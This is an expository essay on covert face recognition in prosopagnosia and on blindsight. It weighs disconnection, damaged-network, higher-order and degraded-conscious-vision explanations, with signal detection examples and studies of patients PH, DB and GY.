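The feeling of familiarity is a further puzzle for this view. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Familiarity and Recognition Memory* describes a model of the cortex in which a single learning trial sharpens the response to an item, making strongly active units stand out more from weakly active ones. This produces a graded signal of how familiar the item is, which healthy people can consciously use to judge familiarity. If PH's brain produced such a signal and settled faster on famous faces, one might expect him to use it when asked which of two faces was famous. On the second view, the signal must have been too weak to guide a single judgement but strong enough to change his average speed over many trials.

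### Healthy people relearn what they have forgotten

Relearning was the most widely used test of covert face recognition, and it has a long history in research on ordinary memory. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to relearn them. He called the difference savings. After a day, relearning took about a third less time than the first learning, though he had forgotten much of the list.

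Wallace and Farah (1992), in *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia*, applied this idea to the patients' test. Prosopagnosic patients who relearn true names more easily than false ones could have normal face recognition that never reaches awareness, but impaired face recognition could produce the same result. Wallace and Farah therefore tested healthy people who had learned face–name pairs and forgotten them. These people also showed savings when they relearned the pairs. They had no brain damage that could have cut a link to awareness, so savings alone cannot be evidence of a cut link.

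The experiment is good evidence against inferring a disconnection from savings. It is weaker evidence that the patients' knowledge has decayed, because psychologists disagree about what forgetting is. Sometimes a memory trace fades, and sometimes it survives but the person cannot retrieve it, as when a name comes back once somebody supplies the first letter. If the volunteers forgot in the second way, their knowledge was temporarily inaccessible, as the first view says the patients' knowledge is.

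### Do the simulated tasks match the patients' tasks?

The network's faces are arbitrary patterns of activity with no eyes or noses, so the network cannot reproduce the finding that PH's advantage for famous faces depended on internal features. Settling on one face is also a different task from judging whether two photographs show the same person. Using settling time as a stand-in for matching time requires the extra, though plausible, assumption that the comparison is faster when each picture settles faster. The three tasks also leave out skin conductance responses, which were the first evidence of covert face recognition.

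Young and Burton point out that the two rival models were developed differently. The interactive activation model was built up step by step to explain effects in normal face recognition, and only later used to imitate PH. The 1993 network was built specifically for covert recognition. A model that already explains one body of evidence and then fits another deserves more credit than one designed with the second in mind. On the other hand, the 1993 network learned its weights from examples, while the links in the interactive activation model were chosen by hand.

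In *Simulation and explanation*, a short 1999 reply to O'Reilly and Farah, Burton and Young list three points on which the two groups still differed: what a model ought to explain, how important distributed representations are, and how to account for provoked overt recognition, in which a patient recognises some faces after a hint, such as being told that the people shown share an occupation. Burton and Young add that the exchange had produced predictions that experiments could test.

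Either model can explain in outline why a hint helps. In the interactive activation model, it moves weakly active person units closer to their threshold. In the distributed network, it adds input to the semantic units, which can turn a partly formed pattern into the right one. Savings are also compatible with both models, since even a weakened link between two single units would be quicker to restore than a new one would be to build.

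The distributed account does make one prediction of its own, that relearning some familiar people's faces should improve a patient's recognition of other familiar people who had no connection with them. The patterns for different people share the same links, so retraining a damaged network on some of its old knowledge can also bring back old knowledge that the retraining left out. Hinton and Sejnowski demonstrated this in 1986 with a network that linked written words to meanings. If each person had a separate unit with its own links, recognition should improve only for people who share facts with those relearned.

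### Intact or only reduced

If the face recognition system is damaged, its covert effects should be smaller than in a healthy person. Yet Burton and colleagues describe PH's pattern of results on indirect tests as normal. This is the most direct conflict between the patient evidence and the second view.

It is hard to tell whether PH's effect is normal. Nobody measured his reaction times before his accident, so researchers can compare him only with other people, who vary widely. Slow responders also tend to show larger effects. Suppose a patient takes 1,200 milliseconds to sort a name and an unrelated face adds 50, while a healthy person takes 600 and the face adds 30. The patient's effect is larger in milliseconds but smaller as a share of the time taken (about 4% against 5%), so whether it counts as reduced depends on which measure the researcher uses. Schacter's observation that most such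 patients do worse than healthy people on indirect tests favours the second view, but PH remains a difficult case for it.

A normal-sized effect would also be evidence against the interactive activation model, because the weakened links in that model pass on less activation. Only Schacter's model, which has a separate route from the face module to behaviour, predicts covert effects at full strength.

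### What a simulation can prove about a brain

Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, discusses two benefits that psychologists claim for a successful simulation. The first is sufficiency, meaning that if a program built on a theory does the task, the theory is enough to produce the behaviour. The second is completeness, because writing a program forces the theorist to fill gaps that can go unnoticed in a verbal account. A successful simulation doesn't show that the brain works the same way, since a quite different program might do the task equally well.

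The 1993 network therefore cannot establish that PH's face recognition system is damaged. It is useful because Schacter's argument for a broken link left out the possibility of a partly damaged module. One working example of a damaged system that fails the direct test and passes indirect ones is enough to show that this omission matters. The network need not resemble a brain closely to serve as that example, but it must reproduce the whole pattern, including forced-choice scores at chance.

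The result can also depend on how modellers damage the network. Removing units, cutting links and adding random noise to the weights do not always have the same effect on the same network, and none of these methods is obviously equivalent to a stroke or a head injury.

The network also makes the contrast between a damaged store and a broken link less clear. Schacter's diagram separates the face module from its link to awareness, whereas in the network the links themselves hold the knowledge. When Farah and colleagues removed hidden units between the face and semantic units, they both destroyed stored knowledge and weakened a connection. The two views still disagree about whether there is a separate awareness system, but the network does not support the idea that a researcher must choose between lost knowledge and lost access to it.

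### A difference between two tests

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, made this point into a general criticism of how neuropsychologists reason from injuries. They usually assume that damage is local, meaning that the undamaged parts of the mind work as before, so whatever a patient loses reveals what the damaged part did. This assumption fails in a network whose groups of units constantly influence one another. When Farah and colleagues damaged the visual side of their network, the undamaged semantic units also behaved differently.

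Face recognition was one of her three examples. Another came from a network that Farah and McClelland (1991) had used in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* to study patients who lose knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of tools and furniture. The network had no separate store for living things, though the patients' pattern of loss might suggest that the brain has one. It divided knowledge into visual (how things look) and functional (what they are for), in proportions taken from an experiment in which people marked phrases of each kind in dictionary definitions. Visual phrases outnumbered functional ones by about 7.7 to 1 for living things and about 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. Damage to the visual knowledge mainly impaired the network's knowledge of living things.

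*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) agrees with Farah that the locality assumption is doubtful, but argues that many neuropsychologists had already given it up and that doing so doesn't commit anyone to distributed representations. The interactive activation model supports the latter point, since its units stand for single people but influence one another throughout. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) complained that Farah treated locality, and the related idea that a system has access only to its own information, too loosely for anyone to assess how her models violated either, though they did not reject her conclusion.

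*Consciousness of Perception After Brain Damage*, a review Farah later wrote with Todd Feinberg, compares covert face recognition with blindsight, unconscious perception in neglect and extinction, and implicit reading in pure alexia, among others. In all of them, the difference between two tests is evidence that some information survives. It doesn't show that the tests draw on separate stores, or that a link between them has broken, because one damaged system can produce the same difference if one test needs more of the information than the other. To support a separate store or a broken link, researchers need evidence that a single weakened system would not produce, such as full-size covert effects in a patient whose direct scores stay at chance over many trials.

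## Third view: perceiving is one ability and judging that one perceives is another

On the third view, telling an X from an O is one ability and judging that one sees an X is another, so an injury may harm the judgement far more than the perception. A patient's awareness can therefore vary separately from the amount of information that gets through. If one weakened system produced the results of both kinds of test, the two should rise and fall together. Most of the evidence for the third view comes from blindsight.

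### The discovery of blindsight

In the late nineteenth century, evidence from the physiologist Munk and others suggested that people who lost the primary visual cortex became completely blind, and that monkeys probably did too. *Roots of blindsight* (2004) traces how this view changed. From the mid-twentieth century, researchers found that monkeys without any primary visual cortex could still locate things and tell some patterns apart. Human patients with similar damage continued to say they were blind.

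Monkeys and people had taken different tests. A monkey cannot tell anyone what it sees, so the experimenter rewards it for choosing correctly. In perimetry, a patient responds only to what he sees. In the early 1970s, researchers began giving people the kind of test used with monkeys.

The patients of Pöppel, Held and Frost guessed where an unseen light was by moving their eyes towards it. An eye movement could be little more than a reflex, since the superior colliculus can help direct the eyes without the primary visual cortex. The 1974 study of DB, who was blind in his left half-field after surgery on the right occipital lobe, was harder to explain this way. DB pointed with his hand, and he could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one, which aiming the eyes does not require.

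According to Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, well-studied patients sometimes get more than 90% of such choices right. Someone guessing between two options would get 28 or more out of 30 right about once in two million attempts. Yet the patients say they are only guessing.

Sceptics suggested that light aimed at the blind side scattered inside the eye and reached the sighted side. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes a control that uses the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The disc has no light receptors, so a small light that falls entirely on it is invisible unless some of it scatters. The patients could not detect a light on the disc, but they reliably detected it on the blind field around the disc. Researchers also ruled out stray glances by tracking the patients' eyes during many of the tasks.

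In a forced-choice test reported in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (2007), DB detected certain patterns better in his blind field than in his sighted one. His sighted field was no worse than that of six people his age, so poor vision on that side does not explain the result. Trevethan and colleagues, who also tested DB in this way, note that his blind field is most sensitive to fairly fine stripes, about three per degree of visual angle, while other patients do best with stripes about three times as wide. The advantage therefore holds only for a narrow range of patterns. Even so, if DB's awareness depended only on how much information got through, he should be readier to report those patterns on his blind side than on his sighted side.

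### GY and the commentary keys

The argument also rests on another patient, GY, who lost sight in his right half-field at the age of eight when a road accident damaged his left primary visual cortex. Brain scans showed that this area was gone except at its rear tip, which serves the centre of gaze. GY could follow a moving target with his hand throughout the blind half-field. Surviving islands of cortex could explain this only if there were a great many of them, and a search with an eye tracker found none.

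Weiskrantz and his colleagues showed GY a spot that moved in one of two directions on each trial. He pressed one of two keys to say which direction, guessing if necessary, and one of two "commentary" keys to say whether he had been aware of the event. Even the slightest experience of it counted as awareness. When the researchers reduced the contrast between the spot and its background, he reported awareness much less often, but he still judged the direction well, even on trials where he reported no experience. He also reported no awareness when the spot moved slower than about 15 degrees a second, though he still judged its direction well.

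GY did report awareness of fast, high-contrast movement, though he said that he did not see or sense anything but "knew" that something had moved and which way. Weiskrantz could therefore compare GY with and without awareness on the same task, at similar accuracy. When researchers later scanned GY in both conditions, his prefrontal cortex was active when he was aware, and his superior colliculus was active when he was not.

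Weiskrantz thought that GY could discriminate but lacked the further step of commenting on what he was doing. Because the comment can be a key press rather than words, Cowey and Stoerig could use this idea to ask whether monkeys have blindsight. Their monkeys lacked the primary visual cortex on one side and could accurately locate lights in the affected half-field. The researchers trained them to press a particular panel whenever no light appeared in the intact half-field. When a light then appeared in the affected half-field, the monkeys pressed the "no light" panel. A monkey that saw the light very dimly might have done the same, so the result does not rule out faint vision.

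"Perceiving" may also be too strong a word for what blindsight patients can do. Phillips and Block discuss a finding by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2007) that DB matches coloured stimuli purely by the wavelength of the light. People with normal vision see a lemon as yellow at noon and at dusk, even though the light reaching the eye differs, but DB seems to lack even a rudimentary form of this ability in his blind field. If perception means registering things in the world rather than the light that comes from them, DB may have lost part of his perception along with his awareness. Evidence from blindsight is also scarce, because only a minority of patients with damage to the primary visual cortex show it when tested.

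### Higher-order theories

Some philosophers and neuroscientists have turned the idea of a separate step into a general theory of consciousness. The philosopher David Rosenthal starts from what he calls the transitivity principle, that a perception is conscious only if the person is in some suitable way aware of having it. Theories that accept this principle are called higher-order theories because they involve two levels of representation. A first-order state represents something in the world, such as a red apple, and a higher-order state represents the first-order state, roughly as "I am seeing a red apple". In Rosenthal's version, the higher-order state is a thought that the person is usually unaware of. If that thought had to be conscious too, it would need another thought about it, and so on without end.

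First-order theories reject the principle and hold that the right kind of first-order state is conscious by itself. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, place first-order states in the early visual areas and higher-order states in the prefrontal cortex and perhaps also parts of the parietal lobe. In 2019, they and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux set out the case for the higher-order approach.

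These theories explain blindsight simply. GY's brain represents the direction of a moving spot, and this representation guides his choice of key. It does not represent GY as seeing the spot, so he has no conscious experience of it and nothing to report. The global workspace theory would instead attribute blindsight to the information not being available widely enough in the brain. Higher-order theorists can accept that the information is available for several purposes, since they think the missing element is the representation of GY as seeing the spot.

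Defenders of this view still have to explain why an injury at the back of the brain should remove a representation that depends on the front. Michel and Lau sketch a possible answer. Some activity is always present in the visual areas without producing experience, so the brain must in effect apply a cut-off to what counts as seeing. If the injury weakens the signals and the cut-off stays where it was, activity that still carries useful information may fall below it and produce no experience.

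Local recurrency theory, a first-order theory, explains blindsight more directly. It holds that a person consciously sees something when activity loops back and forth between visual areas, such as the primary visual cortex and V5, which specialises in motion. Kozuch, in *A new low*, argues that damage to the primary visual cortex prevents these loops, while V5 still receives enough input from the smaller visual routes to support accurate answers. He also describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of V5 normally made healthy people see a moving streak of light. They did not see it when the researchers suppressed the primary visual cortex about 25 milliseconds after stimulating V5. Kozuch adds that damage to the prefrontal cortex has not always caused the loss of visual awareness that higher-order theories would predict, though defenders of those theories dispute this. Blindsight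 alone therefore cannot establish that awareness needs a higher-order state.

Ned Block, who favours a first-order theory, objects that a higher-order state could occur without any first-order state. If the person then had a full conscious experience, there would be no perception for the higher-order state to make conscious, and the transitivity principle would look false. Lau and Brown reply that such cases may really exist, and that they are a bigger problem for Block. A few people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces or patterns, which they describe lucidly and know to be unreal. If visual consciousness requires loops through that area, they should not have these experiences. The reply works against first-order theories that make the primary visual cortex indispensable, but is weaker against one that places the conscious states elsewhere in the visual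 system.

### Matching accuracy in healthy people

Healthy people who see something clearly usually answer questions about it correctly, so comparing trials with and without awareness also means comparing good performance with poor. Lau and Passingham (2006) looked for two conditions in which healthy volunteers answered equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen the stimulus.

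They flashed a small white square or diamond on a black screen, followed by a larger shape, the mask, whose inner edge traced the outline of the first. Accuracy in identifying the first shape is high when the mask follows almost at once, falls at intermediate delays and rises again at longer ones. A short delay and a longer one can therefore give the same accuracy. On each trial the volunteer chose between "square" and "diamond" and then between "seen" and "guessed". At delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds the volunteers identified the shape about equally often, but they chose "guessed" more often at the shorter delay.

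MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), a blog post with extracts from the paper, reports that the brain scans showed only one region, in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, that was more active at the longer delay. The parietal cortex was more active on correct trials than on incorrect ones, but its activity did not differ between the two delays. Lau and Passingham suggested that earlier researchers may have linked the parietal cortex to consciousness because their conscious trials were also more accurate.

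Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the task with 30 students and got the same pattern at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but they doubted what it meant. They argued that at the shorter delay the eye blends target and mask into a single picture, with four small black triangles in the places that neither shape covers. The students could work out the shape from these triangles without seeing it directly. If so, accuracy was equal in the two conditions for different reasons, and students who worked out the shape might fairly have said they "guessed".

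They then ran a version in which the blend offered no such clue. The target was two columns of dots, and 22 new volunteers said which column had a dot missing. Within each of two pairs of delays, accuracy was equal and the volunteers said "seen" about equally often. In a third experiment, Jannati and Di Lollo changed the instruction for pressing "seen" from "actually saw" the target to "think that you saw" it. Volunteers said "seen" much more often, and their accuracy did not change. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016) answer in *Who's afraid of response bias?* that Lau's group had found the effect again with stimuli that gave more similar visual information in the two conditions.

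Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, made a different criticism, attributing the effect to response bias. In their version, volunteers rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The two conditions differed if only ratings of 3 and 4 counted as "seen", but not if 2 counted as well. The difference also disappeared when they measured accuracy with a bias-free forced-choice task. Peters and colleagues answer the point about ratings by arguing that any real difference disappears at an extreme cut-off. They point out that if "overweight" meant over 50 pounds, the United States and Hong Kong would have almost the same proportion of overweight people. They add that later experiments measured accuracy by d′ and still found the effect.

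The reply about cut-offs is sound, but accepting it means granting that the effect is a difference in where people's impressions fall relative to some cut-off for "seen". The effect is also small. Peters and colleagues call it replicable, but Lau's laboratory has stopped using the method because it thinks there are better ones.

An alternative is to vary attention. Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011) showed healthy volunteers striped patterns, with stronger contrast at unattended places so that d′ was the same there as at attended ones. The volunteers reported a pattern more often at the unattended places, whether or not there was one. When asked to judge the stripes' tilt, they rated the unattended stripes as more visible but judged their tilt no more accurately. Lau and Brown doubt that this was merely a strategy for answering. They note that in a follow-up experiment, feedback after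 each trial encouraged the volunteers to correct any bias.

Signal detection theory can explain such a result without any change in the cut-off. In an invented example, a square pushes an internal signal above zero, a diamond pushes it below, and the volunteer answers according to which side of zero the signal falls on. In both conditions, he says "seen" whenever the signal is more than 2 units from zero. In the first condition, the average signal is 1 unit from zero and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, both figures are 2. He is right on 84% of trials in both, because the signal is equally large relative to its own variation. But he says "seen" on about 16% of trials in the first condition and 52% in the second. Higher-order theorists can say that the process that judges whether one is seeing responds to the signal's strength but not to its noisiness. A first-order theorist can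 say that the stronger signals are more vivid experiences.

Researchers have had less success in producing complete blindsight, with no awareness at all, in healthy people. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* reviews an experiment by Peters and Lau (2015), who showed volunteers a faint tilted pattern in one of two intervals. The volunteers judged the tilt for both intervals and bet on their answers. Someone who could judge the tilt without any awareness of it would have no reason to prefer betting on the interval that held the pattern. But the volunteers began to judge accurately and bet usefully at about the same pattern strength. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports a similar result for facial expressions.

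### Relative and absolute claims

These results bear on whether the third view needs to make an absolute claim or a relative one. The absolute claim is that a patient discriminates a stimulus with no awareness of it. The relative claim is that a person is less aware of the stimulus in one condition than in another where they perform equally well.

GY provided such a comparison. Persaud and colleagues (2011) weakened the stimuli in his good half-field until he discriminated them no better than those in his blind one. Michel and Lau report that he then said he was aware of the stimulus on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field.

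The absolute claim is much harder to defend, because even faint awareness on the trials in question would refute it, and no test can prove that there was none. The relative claim allows for some awareness. Michel and Lau accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that it is still far too little to match how well they perform. A vague feeling that something happened would not tell GY which way a spot had moved. The comparison is also made within one person in one experiment, so general caution or a bad day should affect both fields alike.

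The relative claim is weaker because it leaves open whether anyone ever perceives without awareness. It could be true even if GY faintly experienced every stimulus in his blind field, since it requires only that something besides accuracy affects how often he says he is aware. On Phillips's account, that something is GY's criterion for calling a faint, unfamiliar experience "seeing".

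## Fourth view: the patients see faintly and say they see nothing

On the fourth view, blindsight is what Phillips calls "qualitatively degraded conscious vision". A weak conscious signal and a high threshold for saying that he sees something would be enough to explain GY's case. On this view, blindsight involves neither unconscious perception nor the loss of a separate ability to judge that one perceives.

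### An old argument about subliminal perception

The idea is older than research on blindsight. In the late nineteenth century, psychologists showed healthy people things too dim or too far away to make out and asked them to guess what they were. The volunteers complained that they could see nothing, yet they guessed better than chance. Boris Sidis concluded in 1898 that each person contains a second self, which perceives things that the waking self cannot. Later psychologists who used signal detection theory, such as Eriksen in 1960, thought that the volunteers had seen the things well enough to beat chance but too weakly to claim to have seen them.

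Researchers have repeated this argument several times since. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, Phillips (2021) describes Marcel's well-known 1983 experiments on masked words. Marcel counted volunteers as unaware if they scored below 60% on a test where chance was 50%, so some of them could have seen a little. Two years later, Cheesman and Merikle applied a stricter test of awareness and failed to replicate his findings.

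### Scattered light and spared cortex

Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) raised the same doubt about blindsight in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* They reviewed the literature and concluded that light scattering into the intact part of the visual field, or surviving patches of primary visual cortex, could explain every reported case.

They also tested how well people could do using scattered light. They varied the amounts of direct and scattered light from the target for hemianopic patients, and placed the target inside the natural blind spot of healthy volunteers. People did well even when scattered light was their only cue. This shows that scattered light can produce results like those of blindsight, but not that it does so in any particular patient. Weiskrantz's control with the optic disc is evidence against scattered light as the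 explanation, and so is a later comparison. Patients who had lost a whole hemisphere detected only what scattered light would allow on the blind side, while a patient who had lost only the primary visual cortex could detect much dimmer lights than scatter would explain.

Some patients may have spared cortex. In *Residual Vision in a Scotoma*, researchers kept the image steady on one patient's retina and mapped his blind field very densely. They found an island of working vision one degree across, which ordinary perimetry had missed. He could detect and discriminate things there, though he reported not seeing them. A similar search found no such island in another patient, GY, who could detect targets at all but two of the places tested once the researchers made the display brighter and the two intervals easier to tell apart.

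Two commentaries published with Campion and colleagues' article exposed weak points in it. Legg, in *Is subcortical vision necessarily mediated by the superior colliculus?*, argued that the usual tests would miss some kinds of vision that bypass the cortex. In rats, brain centres other than the superior colliculus help to detect large, slowly changing areas, and a small, brief flash would hardly affect those centres. The philosopher Adam Morton noticed that scattered light and spared cortex do not explain why the patients deny seeing anything, because in both cases the information takes the ordinary route through the primary visual cortex.

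A third objection by Campion and colleagues is that the patients have poor vision and deny seeing because they use a stricter criterion when asked whether they see something than when forced to choose.

### How someone can miss almost every light and still find it

Suppose, for example, that a patient's internal signal averages 0 when there is no light and 2 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so his d′ is 2. Suppose also that he says "yes" only when the signal is above 4.

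To pass the cut-off of 4, a light must produce a signal more than two standard deviations above the average for lights. On the bell curve, about 2 lights in 100 do, so he reports only those. A blank passes the cut-off about 3 times in 100,000, so he almost never reports a light that isn't there. Perimetry would classify him as blind.

The examiner then shows the light in one of two intervals and asks which one. The patient compares the two signals, which average 2 with the light and 0 without it, and picks the interval with the larger signal. He is wrong only when the blank interval happens to produce the larger signal.

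The patient chooses the wrong interval when the difference between the two signals falls below zero. The difference averages 2. Its variance is the sum of the two signals' variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Zero is therefore 2 ÷ 1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations below the average. The difference falls below zero about 8% of the time, so the patient picks the right interval about 92% of the time.

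This second calculation does not use the cut-off. On a typical trial the two signals might be 1.8 and 0.3. If the examiner asked about each interval separately, the patient would say that neither contained a light, but he can still tell which signal was stronger.

Good guesses combined with sincere denials therefore do not prove that a patient has two kinds of perception. But the example does not prove that he has only one, because the percentages would be the same if every signal below 4 were unconscious. So Phillips needs other evidence that the weak signals are experiences.

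### GY and the flashed discs

Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) showed GY a black disc, one degree across, that flashed three times in one of two 600-millisecond intervals. GY said which interval contained the disc and whether he had been aware of anything. In some conditions he did well while reporting little awareness.

The results were different when the researchers told GY in advance where the disc would appear. Phillips gives figures for discs 9 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. GY chose correctly on 98% and 97% of trials, respectively, and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. So at 9 degrees he reported no awareness on 35 trials in every 100, and he was right on at least 33 of those 35. Guessing would have given him 17 or 18.

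Signal detection theory can reproduce these figures with a single signal. A score of 98% in a two-interval test implies a d′ of about 2.9. If GY reported awareness whenever the signal passed 2.5, he would report it on about 65% of trials. Raising the cut-off to about 5 would reduce his reports to 2% without making his choices less accurate. Phillips stresses that the discs were the same whether or not GY reported awareness. But telling GY where to attend may also have strengthened the signal, so the extra reports need not come only from a lower cut-off.

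GY said that in this condition he was "seeing a lot", which conflicts with Weiskrantz's view that even type II blindsight never involves seeing.

### What the patients describe

If the patients deny seeing because of the criterion they use, changing the question should change their answers. Stoerig and Barth (2001) flashed a bright white spot, about the size of a thumbnail held at arm's length, at many places in GY's blind field. When told to press a button if he *saw* something, he responded almost only near the centre of gaze, where some of his cortex survives. When told to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the blind field. EY, an early patient of Weiskrantz's, tested as densely blind with the first question and as having a practically full visual field with the second.

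Defenders of unconscious vision can reply that these are two different questions. If GY has non-visual feelings in his blind field, he can accurately answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Phillips answers that the patients' descriptions sound visual. GY compared a moving target to a black shadow on a black background. He found some stimuli so hard to detect that he asked to score his awareness as "minus one or minus two". That request makes little sense unless some of what he called unawareness was very dim awareness.

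The descriptions also resemble those of healthy people. When two discs appear close together, one about 30 to 50 milliseconds after the other, observers see two stationary discs and a dark, shapeless movement between them, which is close to GY's account of movement in his blind field. Stoerig and Barth also had GY compare the two halves of his visual field. He matched a moving bar on his blind side with a faint moving texture on his sighted side, and judged the direction of both about equally well.

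The patients' performance supports the idea that what remains is very strange. DB could tell an X from an O, but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he was probably not seeing shapes. Alexander and Cowey (2010) found that GY could tell red from blue on 92% of trials when the colour appeared suddenly, but performed at chance (48%) when he opened his eyes after it had appeared. He seems to have detected the sudden change, which was more noticeable with some colours, rather than the colours themselves. Their other patient, MS, could locate shapes with sharp edges but performed at chance with blurred ones.

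Phillips infers that patients experience a place as standing out from its surroundings, without any colour or shape that would identify what is there. Someone with that experience might honestly say that he sees nothing, meaning no object. Performance tests alone cannot show that he experiences even that much, so the argument depends heavily on patients' descriptions, and on GY, who has spent decades as a research subject.

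### Why the criterion would be so strict

Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) measured GY's criterion in a yes-or-no test and found a c of about 1.9, a strong bias towards "no". Phillips compares him with healthy people looking at masked shapes. Most of them also lean towards "no", and those with the lowest sensitivity lean furthest, perhaps because they want to avoid reporting things that aren't there. GY is at the extreme end of this range but not far outside it. He is less cautious than the invented patient, whose c was 3. A person with a d′ of 2 and GY's criterion would report about 19% of the lights.

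Several things could raise a patient's criterion for reporting sight. The experience lacks most of what people normally mean by sight, so a patient allowed only the answers "seen" and "not seen" may call a weak experience "not seen". The sighted side also dominates, so the patient may attribute a vague impression to that side. GY has thought of himself as blind on the right since he was eight, and may find hundreds of trials on that side pointless. Phillips adds that GY reads the research about himself and knows that his fame depends on his not seeing. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes, and an explanation that can use so many of them is hard to refute.

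Azzopardi and Cowey tested GY on a task where he said yes or no and on one where he chose between two intervals. With moving stimuli, his sensitivity (d′) was the same in both tasks. With stationary stimuli, it was higher in the forced choice, even after they corrected for the extra information that two intervals provide. A high cut-off for saying yes cannot produce this difference, because it leaves d′ unchanged.

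A cut-off that moves can make d′ lower in the yes-or-no test than in the forced choice. Suppose the true d′ is 2, but the cut-off varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. In the yes-or-no test this has the same effect as extra noise in the signal, so the variance doubles from 1 to 2 and the measured d′ drops to 2 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.4. The forced choice has no cut-off, so its measured d′ is still 2. Azzopardi and Cowey also found that some of GY's answers depended on his answer to the previous trial, as they would if he kept readjusting his cut-off.

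Phillips suggests that people keep a cut-off steady by drawing on past experience. They judge more consistently whether a line is vertical than whether it is tilted by 13 degrees, because they have spent their lives noticing whether things are upright. GY makes no everyday use of stationary things in his blind field, so he lacks such experience with them, though he may have some with movement. Phillips admits that this explanation is speculative, but if it is right, long training with random feedback, perhaps 35 hours, should make a healthy person's cut-off unstable too.

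Some think the cut-off could lie in perception itself rather than in the patient's answers, which is close to Michel and Lau's position. Phillips replies that instructions and answer options shift the cut-off, which is easier to explain if it governs answers. He also thinks it simpler to assume one kind of cut-off than two.

### Healthy people who deny noticing

People without brain damage also deny seeing things that they can describe. In inattentional blindness, someone busy with a task fails to report an unexpected object in plain view. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed volunteers an unexpected object during a visual task, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Those who said no then had to choose between options for the object's location, colour or shape.

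As a group, these people chose correctly more often than chance. The researchers also put the question to volunteers who had been shown no extra object, so they could count false alarms and calculate a criterion, which was conservative.

The result makes it unsafe to take a "no" as proof of blindness, even from a healthy volunteer with no reputation to protect. But it does not show that the deniers consciously saw the object, since believers in unconscious perception would also expect correct guesses after a denial, like those Sidis's volunteers made. Because each person can be surprised only once, the result is an average across people, and some of the deniers may have noticed the object while others took in nothing.

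Phillips thinks a similar explanation may cover neglect and prosopagnosia. He cites Farah's damaged network, which needs only one system, and suggests that its weak signals could be faintly conscious. A strict criterion alone cannot explain the case of PH, who was at chance even in forced choice, so there Phillips also needs Farah's assumption that the direct tests require more information.

### Which hypothesis should come first

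If a faint conscious signal and an unconscious one both fit most of the results, it matters which one researchers should assume by default. In a 2019 article, Berger and Mylopoulos argued that psychologists and ordinary people already accept unconscious perception, so sceptics have to make the case against it. Phillips, however, argues that one conscious signal explains performance in a wide range of tasks, so anyone who adds an unconscious signal has to justify it.

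Phillips also doubts that ordinary people believe in unconscious perception. In one survey, volunteers read about an injured person who is absorbed in a film and reports no pain. Given only two options, 90% chose the one saying that the person still had the pain but wasn't feeling it, over the one saying that there had been no pain. Phillips points out that the person might have felt the pain but not minded or remembered it.

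Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, reply that their account needs only one perceptual process, not two signals. Whether the process is conscious depends on something further, such as entry to the global workspace. They argue that this is no more complicated than a process plus a cut-off for reporting it. They also think simplicity is a weak reason for choosing a theory, since quantum mechanics is far more complicated than Newton's physics and explains more. In their view, it is enough that scientists have good reason to take the hypothesis of unconscious perception seriously.

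This reply weakens the argument from simplicity. Berger and Mylopoulos's more serious complaint is that any evidence of unconscious perception could fail one of Phillips's two demands. If people beat chance in a forced choice, he says they may have seen faintly. If they score at chance and only an indirect test shows an effect, he asks why anyone should say that the *person*, rather than some part of the nervous system, perceived something.

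Phillips would be satisfied by evidence that information can guide a person's deliberate actions without awareness. Berger and Mylopoulos proposed the patient DF as an example. She could not judge the size of objects but opened her hand to the right width when she reached for them. Phillips cites an experiment by Schenk (2012), who used mirrors to control what DF could see and feel at the end of each reach. Without that feedback, her grasp was no more accurate than her judgments of size. The interpretation of her case remains disputed.

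Both sides agree that their hypotheses predict different results if researchers could remove the effect of the criterion. On Phillips's view, people should then report what they had seemed to perceive unconsciously, while on the other view some of it should stay unreportable. Peters and Lau's betting experiment came close to such a test, and found no sign that volunteers could judge accurately without also betting usefully. But Berger and Mylopoulos think the volunteers may have bet on a hunch that something had been there, without seeing it. Phillips himself doubts that the bets measured confidence at all, since a volunteer could bet well just by detecting which interval held the pattern.

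## Do blindsight patients lack awareness, or only readiness to report it?

GY guesses well but says that he sees nothing. On the third view, he doesn't judge that he sees, while on Phillips's view he sees faintly but doesn't call it seeing. An experiment can distinguish these views only if its result doesn't depend on the patient's cut-off for saying "yes".

### Monkeys that classed lights as blanks

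Some of the reasons Phillips gives for GY's strict criterion cannot apply to monkeys, which have no lifelong belief that they are blind on one side and no fame that depends on not seeing. But the monkeys Cowey and Stoerig tested in 1995 behaved much as GY does, locating lights in the affected half-field but classing them as blanks. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* describes them as acting "as if they were unaware of the stimuli".

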